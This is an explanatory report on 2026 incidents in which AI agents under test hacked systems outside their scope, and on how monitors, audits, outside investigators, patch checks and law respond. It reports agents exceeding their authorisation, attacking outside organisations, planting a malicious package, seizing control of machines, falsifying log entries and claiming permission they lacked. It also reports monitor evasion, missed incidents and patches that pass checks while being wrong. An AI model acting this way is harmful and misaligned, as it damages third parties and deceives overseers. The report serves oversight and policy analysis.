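The furniture shop's scope had a weak point because the gateway could detect that a request went to the public site, but not whose order it would open. A monitor that reads what the agent writes and does can catch some of the requests the gateway misses. If the monitor can block actions, it checks each request against the scope first and stops a request for a real customer's order before it reaches the site. An audit happens later, when a person or a model reads the record the next morning and finds that the agent opened the order at 02:14.

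A blocking monitor has to decide within moments, without knowing what the agent will do next, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. An auditor can take days, compare the agent's record with the shop's own logs and question the people involved, but by then the agent has seen the customer's name and address. Companies also use monitors that only alert a person. How much harm these prevent depends on how fast the agent acts and how long people take to stop it.

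Before the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic monitored their tests of hacking skill less than much of their other work. OpenAI monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but usually it used software to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

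### What a record has to contain

An auditor needs to know who ran the agent, under what authority, what it did and what happened as a result. For the shop, that would mean something like this:

| Part of the record | What it would hold | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent | The engineer at the security firm, the exact version of the model and the run's number | Nobody knows whom to ask or which other runs to check |
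| Authority | The signed scope, plus anything the duty engineer allowed later | The auditor can't tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one |
| Each action | The exact request, its target and the time | Nobody can match the agent's record to the shop's server logs |
| Result | What the site sent back and what changed | The auditor can't tell whether the action did any harm |

The authority entry should name the person who gave permission. When Anthropic paused replays of the Opus 4.7 incident and asked the model whether it was authorised to use the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it answered every time that it had none.

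It is easy to overlook the need to record when an agent takes each action. The transcripts that METR studied at OpenAI showed roughly when each agent started and finished, but not the times of its individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those times quickly enough, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had found the exact time.

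A transcript can also omit the results of an agent's actions. Anthropic thinks it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that its internal research model had harmed anyone. The owner of the affected system might have seen the harm immediately in its own logs.

An agent's record can also be incomplete or false. Most of the transcripts METR received lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and more than 7% contained at least one entry that disguised what the agent had done. The false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR couldn't rule out that agents had changed their message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained control of the computers that held it a day earlier. An auditor can check an agent's record against a second one that the agent can't reach, such as the gateway's log or the shop's.

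A complete record is dangerous to share because it may contain stolen passwords, customer data and working exploits. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript from its July incidents and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

### Testing the safeguards on known incidents

Anthropic ran its safeguards on the transcripts of its three main incidents to see which safeguards would have stopped them. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company had built them in August because of those incidents, so they ought to do well on these transcripts.

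Safeguards that Anthropic built for other purposes give a fairer test. The cyber classifiers on its released models would have blocked all three incidents. According to Anthropic, they triggered within the first few pages of text, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They had not detected that anything had gone wrong. When Anthropic ran them on the models' actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, including many from before the model reached the internet.

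This makes the classifiers useful for stopping an ordinary customer from attacking someone. They would be of little use to the shop's security firm, which has permission to hack some computers but not others. Anthropic doesn't run the classifiers in its own hacking tests because they raise too many alarms.

Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, would have stopped two of the three incidents. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. The company now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. With a list of permitted addresses, even a simple monitor could have detected a target outside it.

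A 66% refusal rate, like a limit on pace, protects much better against an attack that needs many steps than against a single harmful action.

An offline monitor, which reads records after the event, would have flagged two of the incidents and missed the one involving Mythos 5.

Auto mode refuses an action and lets the agent carry on, but the new blocking monitors end the run. Anthropic's replays support ending the run. After a refusal, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Reminding the model of its scope worked only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

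However, if an alarm ends the run, false alarms stop harmless work. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, and an agent takes 5,000 actions in a run. If the errors are independent, the monitor will end about 39% of harmless runs (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A firm that loses that many runs will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive or dismiss its alarms. Anthropic found a similar problem in training, where its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms.

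OpenAI did a similar retest and reports that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the tests if staff had acted on the alert.

Retests like these probably make monitors look better than they are, because people who build or adjust a monitor after an incident know what to look for, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI, for example, improved its monitor after its investigation. OpenAI's September escape is better evidence because it was a new case, and the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. But it is only one case, and nobody can count the ones a monitor has missed without searching the records another way.

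### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic began its first search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and by the next day had found three incidents among about 141,000 test runs.

Anthropic's review of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, from January. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. More careful reading of the 141,000 transcripts wouldn't have found the incident, because it was in the runs the agent had left out. Anthropic came across those runs in August while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR.

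Anthropic then ran a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other tests, training and the logs of agents working under other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Spending two minutes on each of the 9.2 million would have taken people about 307,000 hours, or 153 person-years. Two minutes is also far too short, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, so a reviewer would have to read about 16 actions a second to finish in two minutes.

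An audit on this scale therefore has to rely on AI, and its result is only as reliable as the model's reading. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

The first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it might have missed an agent that damaged something on an internal network. That scope was reasonable for the question Anthropic was asking, but the finding of "no other incidents" doesn't cover every kind of harm.

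People usually check the model's work by reading what it flags, which exposes false alarms but not the incidents it missed. To look for those, they would have to read transcripts that the model had cleared. If they read 3,000 of them at random and found no serious incident, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. At that rate, 9.2 million transcripts could still contain as many as 9,200 serious incidents.

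Anthropic could test this better by hiding a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. It could also have another developer's model read the same transcripts, in case Claude tends to overlook certain things that other copies of Claude do.

In its deeper study of the incidents, Anthropic also used models to classify behaviour. It couldn't check every classification by hand, so it puts more trust in comparisons than in single percentages. If a classifier overcounts harmful actions, it will probably do so both with and without a reminder of the scope, so the difference can still be informative.

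Review is easier when there are fewer runs. AISI had only 122 to check after its incident, and it used automated scanning and had experts read runs.

### Outside investigators

A company that audits itself chooses which records to search and what to tell the public. Outside investigators can correct for that only as far as the company gives them access.

METR's investigation at OpenAI covered only dates set by the company and seven agreed questions. Those limits excluded the first forbidden messages, in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model that had led the attack.

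OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way could make agents seem more likely to join the attack than they were. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. To check how complete the records now were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked in the records for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

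METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the material. The model wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The investigators also misunderstood some things themselves, such as a recurring word in the messages, which they thought until the third visit was a project stage when it was an agent's name.

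METR also acknowledges that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, but investigators who depend on such invitations have a reason to be tactful.

Longer-term arrangements began in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

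The October arrangement gives METR better terms than it had before. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report when they wrote METR's earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it removed nothing.

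METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed. Deeper access seems to have made this problem worse, because METR saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

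OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

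The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines, whereas bank supervisors have legal powers that a bank can't refuse. But METR can still publish what it finds, and the missed January incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing records for METR. METR's size matters less if AI does most of the reading, although that brings back the problem of checking the AI.

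### What an audit can do after the harm

An audit makes it possible to tell victims what happened to them. On 27 July, four days after its first search began, Anthropic contacted the three organisations the search had identified. The earliest attack dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach at first hadn't noticed anything. Once they knew, they could look for damage and replace stolen passwords. AISI worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what AISI's agents had left there and to notify the people those agents had contacted.

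Detecting an intrusion does not undo it. Replacing a password keeps an intruder from using it again, but the data that Opus 4.7 downloaded had already left the company. Even a fast automatic check can come too late. The public repository's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. That was fortunate, because searching the transcripts later could not have stopped anyone else from installing it.

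An audit can also help prevent future incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. METR had already documented dozens more across the major companies. Investigators could use a shared log to check whether the same failure keeps recurring, which is hard to see from one company's records.

Sometimes an audit traces an incident to a decision that people made. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was blocked, and one without those exercises that had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. After studying the incidents, the company concluded that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake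 and had probably made the model less well behaved. To learn this, investigators needed the training records and an account of why Anthropic chose the second version, as well as the agent's transcript.

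## Can machine-checked evidence replace human review of findings and patches?

An auditor studies how an agent behaved, but a maintainer who gets a report about the thumbnail library mainly needs to know whether the flaw is real. Loading the photograph that reportedly crashes the library can settle that within seconds. If programs could confirm most findings and patches this way, people could spend their time on questions that programs can't settle.

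### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

The first check is to run the proof of vulnerability on the unpatched program. A crash shows that the flaw exists in that version. A run without a crash is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent, because the test setup may have missed it. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, one planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but Zhang and colleagues found that systems that ran inputs only once had discarded valid proofs. Another flaw showed up only under a particular sanitizer, and just one of the seven teams handled it correctly.

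Some flaws never cause a crash. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit for it. According to Anthropic, the exploit could have let an attacker forge certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. A program that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally, so a machine can detect the mistake only if somebody has defined which certificates it should reject.

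After the patch, the machine runs the crashing input again. If the program no longer crashes, the patch works for that input, but a slightly different one may still trigger the flaw. The contest's organisers therefore tested patches against crashing inputs collected from all the teams. Two teams also briefly fuzzed their patched programs to look for new crashes.

The project's existing tests check only the features someone chose to test, and they may not cover the lines that a patch changes. New tests can cover those lines, but an agent that has misunderstood the program will probably write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. A team can partly avoid this by running the old and new versions on thousands of real photographs and comparing the results, since nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Someone still has to look at the differences and decide which are intended.

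A formal proof is a mathematical argument that the code meets a written specification for every possible input. A small program checks each step. Of the five checks, only this one covers inputs that nobody has tried. Writing such a proof used to take a great deal of work. The one for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Language models can now write these proofs, and nobody has to trust the model, because the checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow. But the proof covers only what the specification states, so a library that refused every photograph could still pass if the specification required only that it never write to memory it shouldn't.

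### A patch that passes all five

Suppose the photograph that crashes the thumbnail library is labeled as 60,000 pixels wide, and only sizes that large can trigger the flaw. The agent's patch makes the library reject anything wider than 4,000 pixels.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the crashing photograph on the old version | It crashes, so the flaw is real |
| Run it on the patched version | No crash |
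| Run the project's 40 test photographs, the widest of which is 3,000 pixels | All pass |
| Run the agent's new tests, one of which expects the library to refuse a width of 4,001 pixels | All pass |
| Prove that the library never writes outside its own memory when it reads a photograph | The proof succeeds |
| Open a hospital X-ray 5,000 pixels wide | The library refuses it |

The patch closes the flaw, but the hospital's doctors lose the thumbnails of their X-rays. The two maintainers may not know that a hospital uses their library. A better patch would calculate the size safely and still accept large photographs. Both patches would pass the project's tests and the proof, so the maintainers can't use those results to choose between them.

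One failed check is enough to reject a patch, but a pass shows only that nothing went wrong in the cases somebody thought to include. Running the original and patched versions on real photographs would probably have revealed that the patch refuses those wider than 4,000 pixels. If one photograph in 500 is that wide, a comparison on 10,000 of them would turn up about 20 refusals. A maintainer could then see what users would lose before accepting the patch.

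### How often are passing patches wrong?

Researchers knew about this problem before language models wrote patches. In 2015 Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the patches reported for three automatic repair systems and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong. Most only deleted some of the program's functionality.

After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues measured how often language models write patches that pass automatic checks but are wrong. Their two simple agents produced 110 patches that passed every check: the program built, the crashing input no longer crashed it, and the functional tests passed. Two people read the patches and found that 46 were wrong, 37.7% of one agent's and 45.6% of the other's.

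Some of the errors resemble the invented X-ray case. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges, because each pixel's colour depended partly on its neighbours. Another patch, to a tool that unpacks archives, changed where links inside the archive pointed when it should only have checked them. Agents often dealt with infinite loops by limiting the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch removed a line that freed memory, so the program no longer crashed but slowly used up the computer's memory.

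The finalists' own systems mostly did better, but the results varied enormously:

| Team | Share of submitted patches that were correct |
|---|---|
| Shellphish | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% |
| Theori | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% |

The two lowest scores come largely from bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges, so they reflect how those systems submitted patches more than how well they could repair code. Shellphish filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each one for five minutes, but Zhang and colleagues think it may also have had easier flaws to fix. The more accurate systems generally tested patches against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch. Systems also grouped everything they had submitted about each flaw. Eight of the 99 groups were wrong, seven of them because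 the patch had failed.

Both agents in the follow-up test used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. It is hard to find out how many fewer, because measuring the rate takes the human reading that the checks are supposed to replace. Zhang and colleagues spent only two person-weeks on it, or about 45 minutes per patch. A company with ten patches a week has time for that, but two volunteers with a hundred don't.

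### What a confirmed crash leaves open

Machine checking suits findings better than patches, because a crash is hard to fake. But after confirming a crash, a maintainer still has to decide what it means.

Reviewers first need to know whether an attacker can reach the code. A harness passes data straight to one function, while a real website may reject or resize a photograph before it reaches the library. An agent can provide better evidence by uploading the photograph to a complete test copy of a website. That would answer the question for one website, but others may have different settings.

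The project also has to decide whom it promises to protect, and from whom. If an administrator loads a damaged settings file, the server may crash, but most projects wouldn't call that a vulnerability, because the administrator could have switched the server off anyway. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes a post by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, which says that Linux kernel developers issue their own CVEs and argue that almost any bug affecting a running system could be a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers treat most such findings as ordinary bugs. The same kind of crash could therefore get a CVE in one project and a routine fix in another, and a machine can apply either rule only after people have chosen it.

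A working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is serious, but a failed attempt to build one may only mean that the agent wasn't good enough. The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings agreed with the model much more often about whether a flaw was real than about how serious it was.

It is also hard to determine automatically whether two crashes have the same cause. The contest included five separate flaws in one long function, differing only in the line where they occurred, and several systems counted them as one. The opposite mistake is more annoying for a maintainer, because a hundred reports of one flaw look like a hundred flaws until somebody reads them. The organisers also mixed false alerts in with genuine ones. Teams that relied on finding a matching crash could confirm a genuine alert but could not reject a false one, and Team Atlanta wrongly confirmed two false alerts by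 matching them to crashes.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures stopped email for millions of people, grounded flights across the United States and delayed payments between banks. Many people blamed hurried patching. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three unnamed people who told The Washington Sun about private talks with members of Congress. According to them, Wall Street executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) said in those talks that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems.

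The public explanations support this much less clearly. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, went through nine outages from those six days and found only one, at the NSA, that news reports explicitly connected to patching vulnerabilities. The main cases are these:

| Outage | Stated cause | Stated link to fixing vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A defect from a July update, exposed by heavy traffic and reduced capacity | None |
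| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data | None |
| Workday (payroll software), 13 November | Backup systems wrote to the live databases | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A "software bug" | None |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Not published | None |
| NSA, 17 November | Patches to PHP, a widely used programming language | Yes |
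| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None |

The public account of even the NSA case is incomplete. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart properly after the PHP patches (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). A source had told Matishak earlier that the network had been unstable for weeks. When the outage entered its second day, nobody had said publicly whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

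Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. Some analysts found that plausible, but Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026) that "no one has fully explained anything". Security patching clearly caused trouble at the NSA and may have done so at Apple and JPMorgan Chase, which have published few details. The detailed explanations for the FAA and Microsoft outages point to other causes. The private accounts from the banks could still be right, but nobody has published evidence for them.

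The number of patches is still a reason to take the worry seriously. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure at a large organisation, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one serious failure in a month then rises from 16% to 75%, even though the fixes are no worse than before. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), Bank of America has brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos found. Hiring on that scale may help the bank test its patches properly, but few organisations can afford it.

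### Why Microsoft's checks failed

Microsoft's outage is a better lesson about testing than about haste. Its July update had passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

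On 12 November, during the busiest part of the North American day, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, moved to the servers that handle email. Nearly 14% of those servers' capacity was out of service at the time. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) describes this combination as within normal limits, so the servers should have coped. Instead, as each server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next and triggered the same defect there. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

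Microsoft has tools for rolling back a bad update, but they couldn't quickly undo a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed the servers again as soon as they came back.

### Releasing fixes quickly and carefully

Operators often delay patches because they fear this sort of failure. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, the most common reason for putting off a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 83% were concerned about the extra work from a high volume of updates and only 44% felt prepared for it. The head of a company that helped to sponsor the survey wrote the post, but the finding fits what operators have said elsewhere. Proving that more flaws are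 real won't shorten these delays, because these operators already believe the flaws are real and need evidence that the patch is safe.

Canonical now releases Linux kernel updates every two weeks. While it prepares a patch, it tries to offer a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. If there isn't one, it tells users so and suggests general precautions. A workaround might switch off the affected feature, which can be as disruptive for users as the 4,000-pixel limit was for the hospital, but they know which feature is off and can switch it back on once they have the patch. The regular schedule also lets technicians plan their testing. The weakness of this approach is that attackers may need far less than 24 hours to turn a published flaw into an exploit.

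In a staged release, a company sends the patch to a small share of its users, watches for trouble and then gradually sends it to the rest. Automatic rollback restores the old version if errors rise above a set level. The need for both became obvious in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without staging it and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An automatic checker should have rejected the update but had a bug itself. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this was too late for computers that could no longer start, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

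A first stage catches only the problems that its users run into. If 3,000 organisations use the thumbnail library and 30 of them get the patch first, there is a 99% chance that the hospital isn't one of them. Microsoft's defect got through a far longer trial than most staged releases would provide. Staging also leaves everyone in the later groups exposed while attackers study the patch, so a company may have to shorten the stages for the flaws that matter most. Rolling back a patch exposes users too, because it brings the flaw back.

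These methods make it reasonable to save human review for high-risk changes. A team might let a patch through automatically if it changes only a few well-tested lines, doesn't affect how the program handles a large collection of real data, and is easy to reverse. People would review patches that affect logins or encryption, or that make a program refuse something it used to accept. The last rule would have caught the X-ray problem. At 45 minutes each, reviewing all 1,400 of Microsoft's October fixes would take about 1,050 hours, while reviewing a tenth of them would take 105.

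The team should sort patches by what they could break rather than by how serious the flaw is, since a critical flaw may need only a one-line fix while a minor one may require rewriting code that every customer depends on. The team should also have people read a random sample of the patches that went through automatically, to estimate how many are wrong.

### Companies fixing their own code

The companies that used Claude Security on their own code made their 2,100 patches at about 100 a day, compared with about three a day that Anthropic learned of in open-source projects. The companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, so access to Mythos Preview doesn't explain the difference.

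Anthropic hasn't said how many companies took part or how many of the 2,100 patches later needed correcting, so the figure is evidence of speed, not quality. The two groups also had different flaws to fix. Still, a company has advantages when it relies on machine checks. It can run the patched program against its own customers' data, release it in stages and see within minutes whether errors are rising. If a patch removes a feature that customers need, they complain to the company that wrote it, and the company can roll back the patch that day.

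The two volunteers who maintain the thumbnail library have little of this. Once they publish a new version, anyone can install it at any time, and they can't see what happens on other people's servers. They may also be unable to afford the computing power for thorough checks, since the systems in DARPA's final had budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Anthropic is supporting an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process reports, but the volunteers would also benefit if the organisations that depend on them shared tests. The hospital could give them an artificial X-ray 5,000 pixels wide, containing no patient data, and any later patch that made the library reject the image would fail the test.

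## Who is responsible, and who may say no?

Suppose the security firm that tests the furniture shop forgot to block the payment company's address, and its agent broke into that company's server. The shop had agreed to the test, but it couldn't agree on the payment company's behalf. A person who did this on purpose would be committing a crime in the United States and Britain, but when an agent does it, it's much less clear that anyone has committed a crime.

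### Authorisation and intent

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar. It requires that the offender intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. The agent clearly had no authorisation, but a court can't convict software, and nobody at the firm meant the agent to enter the payment company's server.

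The British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 requires intent, so the firm's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether it should also be an offence to negligently or recklessly release an AI system that breaks into computers. Section 3 does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the offender knows that the act is unauthorised.

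Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest how a company might be held responsible under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One offence in the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. Even then, the access itself would have to be intentional, because recklessness is enough only for the damage.

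Their precedents have the same weakness. In both cases the defendant meant to access the computers or car involved, whereas OpenAI never meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had designed a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military machines. In 2021 another court allowed a claim that a remote software update, which Porsche had sent deliberately, damaged a car.

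Criminal liability depends largely on what the people in charge knew. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If a user orders an agent to hack someone, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty in the ordinary way. If the user gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable and whether the user deliberately avoided finding out what the agent was doing. The hardest case to prosecute is an agent that leaves its authorised scope in a way nobody expected. Ignored warnings or disabled safeguards would make prosecution easier. OpenAI's case involved both, but they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents would attack another company.

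### Paying for the damage

Civil claims don't always require intent. To win a negligence claim, the payment company would have to show that the security firm failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that foreseeability becomes easier to argue as such incidents become more common. AISI's agents, for example, went out of bounds days after OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

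A recent California law generally prevents companies that develop, modify or use AI from avoiding civil liability solely because the AI acted autonomously. The CFAA also allows civil claims, but the claimant has to show a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intent.

In the closest court case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent used customers' own passwords to shop on Amazon after Amazon had told it to stop. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March. The law firm Alston & Bird found the ruling instructive because the judge focused on Amazon's refusal rather than on who had directed each visit. But on 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on a claim, so the injunction is now weak support for the idea that an owner's refusal alone decides whether an agent may access a system.

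Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. No prosecution or civil claim over the break-in appears to have followed. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, and the company joined OpenAI's access programme for defenders.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and what containment they relied on. Such a record could help rebut a charge of recklessness, but it could also prove that the company understood the danger and went ahead.

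### A voluntary framework and a compulsory shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

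The order also directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, although prosecutors still have to prove intent. Another provision, which bears more directly on the backlog of reports, set a 30-day deadline for creating a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm findings and prioritise patches. The order names the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure as partners but doesn't mention volunteer maintainers.

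Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. The government had concluded that their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Access returned on 1 July. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called export control "a blunt trade instrument" with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

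The executive order is still in force, but how the government uses it is largely secret. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime". Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model will remember what happened to Anthropic in June.

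Neither measure requires a developer to control agents in an internal test. The June directive concerned safeguards on what customers could do. Less than four weeks after Mythos 5 returned, it tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project while AISI was testing it with safeguards switched off.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to report incidents, preserve the records and keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Penalties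 could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

The sponsors present the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, but the draft might not have required OpenAI to report it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the events that the draft makes reportable: at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, loss of control, and a model that sabotages a shutdown order or hides its actions or abilities from its monitors. These events count only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

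There is a sensible reason for that exemption. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and they might test less if they had to report every instance. But Hugging Face wasn't part of the test. The exemption could end when an agent affects an outsider's system.

A duty to keep a working off switch might have helped in September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, if that duty covers internal research models. It would not have helped in June, when staff chose to let the test run.

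The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. When the bill was introduced, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

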